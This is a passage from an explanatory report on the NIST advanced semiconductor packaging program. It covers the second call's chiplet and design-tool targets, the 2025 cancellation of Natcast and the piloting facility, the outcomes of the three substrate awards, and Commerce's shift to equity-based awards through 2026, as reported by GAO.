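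High-performance teams also had to study, but not build, a package of about 50,000 mm² with 1,000 or more chiplets. A square of that size would be 224 mm on each side, too big for the first call's 210 mm square of silicon, though a whole round wafer or a large glass or organic panel could hold a package of that area. NIST wanted the package to keep working for three years without replacement parts, assuming a 5 percent failure rate, which could mean 50 failed chiplets in a package of 1,000.

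Teams had to build a smaller system. NIST suggested at least 32 chiplets per package and required teams to connect eight packages and run two applications on them. Teams also had to make a second version by swapping one or more chiplets, possibly for ones that others had designed independently.

The most useful test would have been an independent chiplet, designed by an outsider from the socket specification alone. If it had worked, it would have been evidence for the reuse that the vision paper depended on. However, NIST let each team define its own sockets and said only that it would promote convergence among them. Several incompatible sets could have divided a market that was still very small.

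NIST adapted Vinnakota's target as an example of success after ten years. The ten people with $10 million would now have ten months to produce a prototype.

### Design tools

Design software cannot handle more than about 100 million circuit elements at once, so engineers divide a large chip into blocks and reassemble them at the end. They can extend this method to a few chiplets, but NIST judged that it would not work for hundreds. It asked for a simpler way to describe a chiplet, covering properties such as size, connections and heat without every detail of its circuits. With such descriptions, software could plan a package of 1,000 chiplets as one system.

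For a design of that size, NIST required the software to complete a rough trial within two hours and estimate power, temperature, performance, area and cost to within 10 percent of their final values. A detailed design could take up to eight hours, and its estimates had to be within 2 percent. The final checks before manufacturing could take up to 24 hours.

The computing power needed was allowed to grow only in proportion to the number of chiplets. This is hard to achieve because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of that number, and 1,000 chiplets form 499,500 pairs. The software would probably have to identify the pairs that matter, such as neighbours that heat each other, and ignore most of the rest.

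Other teams could work on security or on testing and repair. Security tools had to detect a malicious chiplet when the system starts up, which matters more when parts come from many suppliers. Repair tools had to work around faulty wires without replacing a chiplet. NIST also wanted an independent team to check the other teams' software, host it online, and maintain a design kit, a set of files describing every process in the piloting facility.

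### One package, five teams

Suppose a company wants to build a package for training AI models, with 32 processor chiplets on a glass substrate. Each chiplet is 10 mm square, and the whole package uses 2 kilowatts.

The chiplet team chooses a contact pitch of 10 µm. A full grid under one chiplet has 1,000 rows of 1,000 contacts, and the whole package has 32 million contacts. The substrate's pads need the same pitch. If its makers used 12 µm, the misalignment would grow by 2 µm with each contact, and after five contacts the pads would be off by a full position.

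The equipment team's bonder has to place each chiplet within 1 µm. At 1,000 chiplets an hour, it can place all 32 in about two minutes, but only if the chiplets and substrate carry readable alignment marks. The power team has to supply 2,500 amperes, an average of 78 per chiplet. Each contact it uses for power leaves the chiplet team one fewer for data.

The cooling hardware may need the same space as the connector team's optical fibres, and whoever finishes the package has to attach both without damaging either. The design software needs this information before production starts. If the bonding team later finds it needs wider gaps, the wires get longer and the designers have to recalculate timing and heat.

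NIST reduced the risk of such conflicts by repeating the same targets across areas. The targets for cutting, bonding and sockets include the same five chiplet sizes, from 2 × 2 mm to 10 × 10 mm. NIST also required recipients to sign an agreement with one another. They had to exchange information freely, settle who was responsible for each interface and protect one another's trade secrets. If they could not agree, NIST would decide what to do.

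The schedules fitted together less well. If all the projects had started on the same day, the chiplet teams would have had to finish designing their first packages by month 33. By then, the design-tool teams would have had to deliver only an early version of the software for detailed design, with a fuller test version due by month 48. The chiplet teams would probably have had to use existing tools. Those might have been adequate for packages with 32 chiplets, but using them would have left the new software, which much larger systems needed, untested on those packages.

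### The rules and the position in January 2025

NIST kept the first call's four phases, now over five years. After each phase, it would decide whether to continue, revise or stop a project. It would commit money only for the first phase. Later decisions would depend on the project's results, the available money and the office's current priorities, so a successful team could still lose its funding if the priorities changed.

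The ban on spending the money on construction also remained. Applicants could still choose whether to contribute their own money, but any contribution they promised would become binding. Only US organizations could lead a project, and foreign partners needed NIST's approval.

Applicants again had to plan for commercial viability and domestic production, and to explain any production abroad. Planning made them look for buyers early, but it could not create the demand that Sikorski had found missing. NIST was stricter about ownership. At least one US entity had to own or co-own any resulting inventions for a period of years, and nobody could sell them to a foreign adversary.

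NIST expected to finish reviewing the concept papers around February 24, 2025. Applicants invited that day would have had until April 25 to submit full applications, which NIST would then have had to review before negotiating milestones. The first call had taken almost 11 months from publication to final awards. At the same pace, NIST would have made awards under the second call in about September 2025, although publishing the call did not oblige the department to make any. On January 31, 2025, eleven days after the change of administration, NIST was still reviewing the concept papers and had made no awards under the second call.

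## Cancellations, pauses and a new funding route, 2025 to 2026

When the administration changed in January 2025, NIST had committed or offered nearly all of the program's $3 billion. It had awarded $300 million for the three substrate projects and $1.1 billion to Natcast for the piloting facility, and was reviewing concept papers for the second call, worth $1.55 billion. By July 2026, the substrate teams had received about $11.3 million in total, and the piloting facility had lost its funding and its operator. The $11.3 million figure and the details of the cancellations come from *Semiconductors* (2026), an August report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

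### The piloting facility and the end of Natcast

Commerce and Natcast had picked the Arizona State University Research Park in Tempe as the planned site for a facility to serve both the packaging program and the National Semiconductor Technology Center. The Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Arizona State University Research Park as Planned Site* described the facility as the first in the world for research combining advanced packaging with 300 mm front-end manufacturing, the making of circuits on wafers. With both on one site, engineers who traced a bad bond to uneven copper on a chip could have changed the polishing step and tried again without waiting for an outside fab.

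A former Commerce official told AIP that the technology center's three planned facilities were meant to fill the gap between small experiments in university labs and development work on a company's production line. This gap is wide in packaging. A university can bond a handful of chips, but a manufacturer needs to know the yield over thousands and is unlikely to stop a profitable line to find out.

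Natcast had made only a preliminary subaward to the Arizona Commerce Authority, which was to run prototyping with Arizona State, when Commerce canceled Natcast's funding by letter in August 2025, on legal grounds. The Government Corporation Control Act bars an agency from setting up a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically allows it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised that creating Natcast had broken this rule, so Commerce treated its agreement with Natcast as void. In its written opinion of September 2, the office found that the CHIPS Act had not specifically authorized such a corporation, that Commerce had "established" Natcast, and that Natcast acted as an agency.

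The claim that Commerce established Natcast is the most open to dispute. In 2023, NIST advertised for members of a selection committee, which chose a board that formed the nonprofit. Private citizens therefore formally created Natcast, but the department started the process and supplied the money. The Office of Legal Counsel had earlier told Commerce that the arrangement was lawful, but changed its mind after finding errors in its own reasoning. GAO reported the later opinion without judging it.

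Natcast laid off all its staff and closed in September 2025. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for shutdown costs such as leases. GAO estimated that the technology center had lost at least two years of planning time because of the change of approach.

GAO put Natcast's awards at $7.4 billion and did not list the $1.1 billion for packaging separately. The $7.4 billion appears to include it, because Natcast's awards, a $285 million manufacturing institute and one $100 million substrate award already add up to the roughly $7.8 billion in canceled research awards that GAO counted.

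The legal problem concerned the operator, so Commerce could in principle have found another operator for the same plant. In April 2026, the department issued a new charter for the technology center, under which it will run the center itself. GAO mentioned no replacement for the piloting facility.

### The three substrate awards

In May 2025, four months after the final awards, Commerce began considering changes to fit them to the new administration's priorities. GAO reported no technical or financial failing by any of the teams. It described three different outcomes but did not attach names to them:

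- One recipient received about $11.3 million for milestones it had completed through April 2025. It kept working and completed more milestones between May 2025 and February 2026, but Commerce did not pay for those. The recipient stopped work in February.
- Commerce terminated one award in April 2026, before the company holding it had received anything.
- One recipient still had its award but had received no money. GAO did not report how far its work had got.

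As of July 15, 2026, Commerce was still deciding whether to amend or cancel the two remaining awards. If it cancels them, the recipients can reapply through the broad agency announcement, but they may not be funded.

GAO did not name the recipient of the terminated award but called it a "company", which suggests it was not Arizona State. GAO also wrote that "the second award" was terminated, just after listing the awards in the order Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State. If it kept to that order, Applied Materials lost its award, Absolics was the team that stopped work, and Arizona State was still waiting for its first payment. This reading is plausible, but GAO may have left out the names on purpose, and the order may mean nothing.

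The agencies' and recipients' web pages leave the matter unclear. At the end of August 2026, four months after the termination, NIST's program page still listed all three awards as final. In May 2026, Arizona State University still described SHIELD USA as a five-year, $100 million project.

GAO counted only $16.1 million in payments to research awardees, excluding Natcast and the manufacturing institute. The single substrate recipient received $11.3 million of that, and seventeen small-business awards account for the other $4.8 million. Commerce pays only after a team completes a milestone, so the team has to cover its own costs until then. One team did so for ten months and was not paid.

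### What the recipients did next

In March 2026, TrendForce's *SKC Reportedly Channels Over Half of ₩1T Capital Increase Into Absolics* (2026) reported that SKC would give its subsidiary Absolics more than 600 billion won, roughly $390 million, from a sale of new SKC shares. That was nearly four times the federal research award. Absolics later announced its own 400 billion won share issue, and SKC's board agreed in September to buy its portion for about 281 billion won, according to 박 (2026), in *SKC, 앱솔릭스에 2810억 원 출자…유리기판 상용화 '속도'*. The two SKC sums probably overlap, since SKC had raised money for Absolics earlier in the year.

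Applied Materials is the other owner of Absolics, with 29.95 percent, according to SKC's *Absolics Announces 400 Billion KRW Rights Issue*. Applied Materials, which NIST chose to develop silicon cores, therefore also has a large stake in glass ones.

Absolics' product was still not on the market in late August 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that samples from the Covington plant were going through reliability tests in Taiwan, with results possible before the end of the year. No commercial product yet used a glass core. Absolics had first planned mass production for early 2024, but hundreds of panels had broken every couple of days in its early production runs. The loss or delay of a grant cannot fully explain why the product was late, because Absolics missed its 2024 date before NIST had made any award. Better-funded rivals were also late, with Samsung Electro-Mechanics aiming for the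 second half of 2027 and Intel for around 2030.

Analysts at IBK Securities were more hopeful. Citing Absolics' hiring, patents and spending, they judged that the company was moving from development to improving its yield and winning customers' approval, according to Financial News' *SKC Glass Substrates Enter Yield Stabilization Phase... “First Mass-Production Qualification Is Key* (2026). That evidence shows where Absolics is putting its effort, but not how many good panels it makes.

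Applied Materials' engineers published their silicon-core results in autumn 2025, after Commerce had begun to reconsider the awards. In May 2026, the company announced an agreement to buy NEXX, which makes equipment for depositing material on large packaging panels. Applied Materials expects panels to allow bigger AI processors. The silicon-core project uses round 300 mm wafers, so the purchase strengthens the company in a competing format regardless of the project's outcome.

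In May 2026, Arizona State still listed its industrial partners, including Heidelberg Instruments. Heidelberg's machines write patterns directly, which Deca's Adaptive Patterning requires. The university's project page gave targets but no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how close the team is to making wires 0.5 µm wide. SHIELD USA will also no longer share a site with Natcast's prototyping facility, as originally planned.

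### The second call

In August 2026, GAO listed no award under the second call, and later that month NIST described only the substrate awards on its program page. Neither reported whether NIST had invited any full applications, or whether it had formally closed the competition.

After August 2025, the second call could hardly have gone ahead as written, because its equipment projects and prototype money both depended on the piloting facility. Without the call, the substrate teams would also lose the obvious source of the research projects they must supply with substrates. If Commerce revives the two remaining awards, it will have to find other users for the substrates or drop the requirement.

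### The broad agency announcement

In September 2025, Commerce opened a different route to the research money by issuing a broad agency announcement, which lets applicants propose their own projects instead of answering a call on one subject. According to GAO, it was to be the main way of making awards for the packaging program, the technology center and a manufacturing institute. Commerce did not mention this purpose in the announcement, which listed its interests as artificial intelligence, quantum technology, biotechnology, biomanufacturing, bringing inventions to market, and standards.

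Packaging is not on that list but is still eligible. By law, the technology center must emphasize four technical areas, including assembly, testing and packaging, and Commerce accepts projects in all four. Unlike in 2024, applicants do not have to propose packaging projects. NIST set matching targets in 2024 so that the results would fit together, whereas an open solicitation can fund a good bonding machine and a good substrate that are incompatible.

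The financial terms are also new. Commerce may require a company to give the government a return on its money, as shares, warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), licenses to inventions, royalties or another share of revenue. On April 20, 2026, NIST (2026) amended the announcement to allow investments in companies, with an expected term of five years. GAO reported that a company receiving such an investment does not have to spend it on a particular research project.

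Commerce argues for these terms on the grounds that taxpayers should share in the gains. Its best example comes from the separate program for factories. In August 2025, the department took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel. The stake was worth $8.9 billion then and about $44.6 billion by July 15, 2026.

The terms suit some packaging research better than others. A start-up can hand over shares, while a public university has none and would have to offer licenses or royalties. More importantly, some of the work NIST wanted in 2024 was valuable because everyone could use it. A standard socket for chiplets, for example, may save a whole industry money without earning much for its designer. If Commerce chooses projects partly for their financial return, it will tend to pass over such work, even though the chiplet market described in the vision paper depends on it.

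### Packaging money in 2026

Commerce's first three final awards after the change totaled $900 million, and none was for packaging. SandboxAQ received $500 million to use artificial intelligence to search for new chip materials, I-Pulse received $250 million for silicon-carbide chips, and xLight received $150 million for a new light source for lithography. Commerce also made nine preliminary awards for quantum computing, worth about $2 billion in total.

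Packaging appeared on July 29, 2026, when the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent with seven companies for a total of $874 million. Three of them overlap with the program's original research areas:

| Company | Maximum | Purpose | Closest research area in 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical links placed right beside AI processors | Photonics and connectors |
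| Multibeam | $140 million | Assembling and stacking chips, with thousands of wires between them | Equipment, tools and processes |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulation between layers of wiring in chips and packages | Materials and substrates |

Multibeam's project is the most direct match. Thintronics works on a narrower problem, the energy that fast signals in copper wires lose to the surrounding insulation. Insulation that absorbs less energy lets signals travel farther or use less power. GlobalFoundries' project is mainly about photonics, although Executive Gov reports that the company also counts advanced packaging as part of the work. A fourth company, Aeluma, would receive up to $30 million for "substrate technology", which here means the base on which it makes lasers and light detectors, not the base of a package.

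Multibeam and Thintronics together would receive up to $190 million, about 5 percent of the $3.8 billion in final and preliminary research awards that Commerce had announced by the end of July. Including GlobalFoundries raises the share to 13 percent. The original plan allocated about 27 percent of the $11 billion for research to packaging.

Commerce still has to examine the companies and approve the funding before the letters can lead to final awards. It will take a minority stake in each company. It has not published a pitch, yield or layer count for the packaging projects, so outsiders cannot compare them with the 2024 targets.

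Commerce also did not mention the packaging program when it announced the letters. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Thintronics wins proposed US CHIPS incentives for advanced substrate technology* that Thintronics' agreement is with the department and the CHIPS R&D Office. That office also runs the packaging program, so Commerce could easily count the project toward the program, but it has not publicly done so.

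The next round again moved away from advanced packaging. In October, Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards to 4 firms* (2026) reported funding for power semiconductors, including modules and materials. A power module holds several chips in one package, but it is designed to handle high currents and voltages, not to pass data through thousands of fine contacts.

Meanwhile, the factory grants that NIST had paired with the research continued. By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42 percent of its direct factory awards. Commerce had spent about 5 percent of the research appropriation. By July, nine of the 49 factory projects involved assembly, testing or packaging. American packaging plants may therefore open without the research NIST planned for them to use.

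### What the law still requires

The 2021 law requires Commerce to establish the packaging program and coordinate it with the technology center. GAO criticized Commerce for starting to change the awards before it had a plan or timeline for meeting this requirement in another way, but did not conclude that it had broken the law. Commerce did not answer that criticism with the new awards, because it had not explained publicly how they would serve any of the research programs in the law.

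Coordination will also be difficult while the technology center is still mostly a plan. The new charter lists the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation as members, but in May 2026 Commerce officials told GAO that they had not yet approached any of them.

Congress reserved $2.5 billion of the 2022 funds for packaging. It is unclear how much of that money is still available for packaging, because GAO traced the new awards only to the research appropriation as a whole.

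GAO recommended that Commerce either decide promptly to go ahead with the two remaining substrate awards or produce a plan and timeline for meeting the law without them. The first option would require only those two awards, worth $200 million, which is less than a tenth of what NIST had planned to spend.

Commerce accepted the recommendation in a letter of July 22, 2026, which GAO printed with its report. The department wrote that it was "currently engaging with the existing awardees" but gave no date for a decision. It also referred to three existing awards, although it had terminated one in April. GAO listed the recommendation as open when it published the report on August 6 and asked Commerce to act within a year, though it has no power to compel the department.
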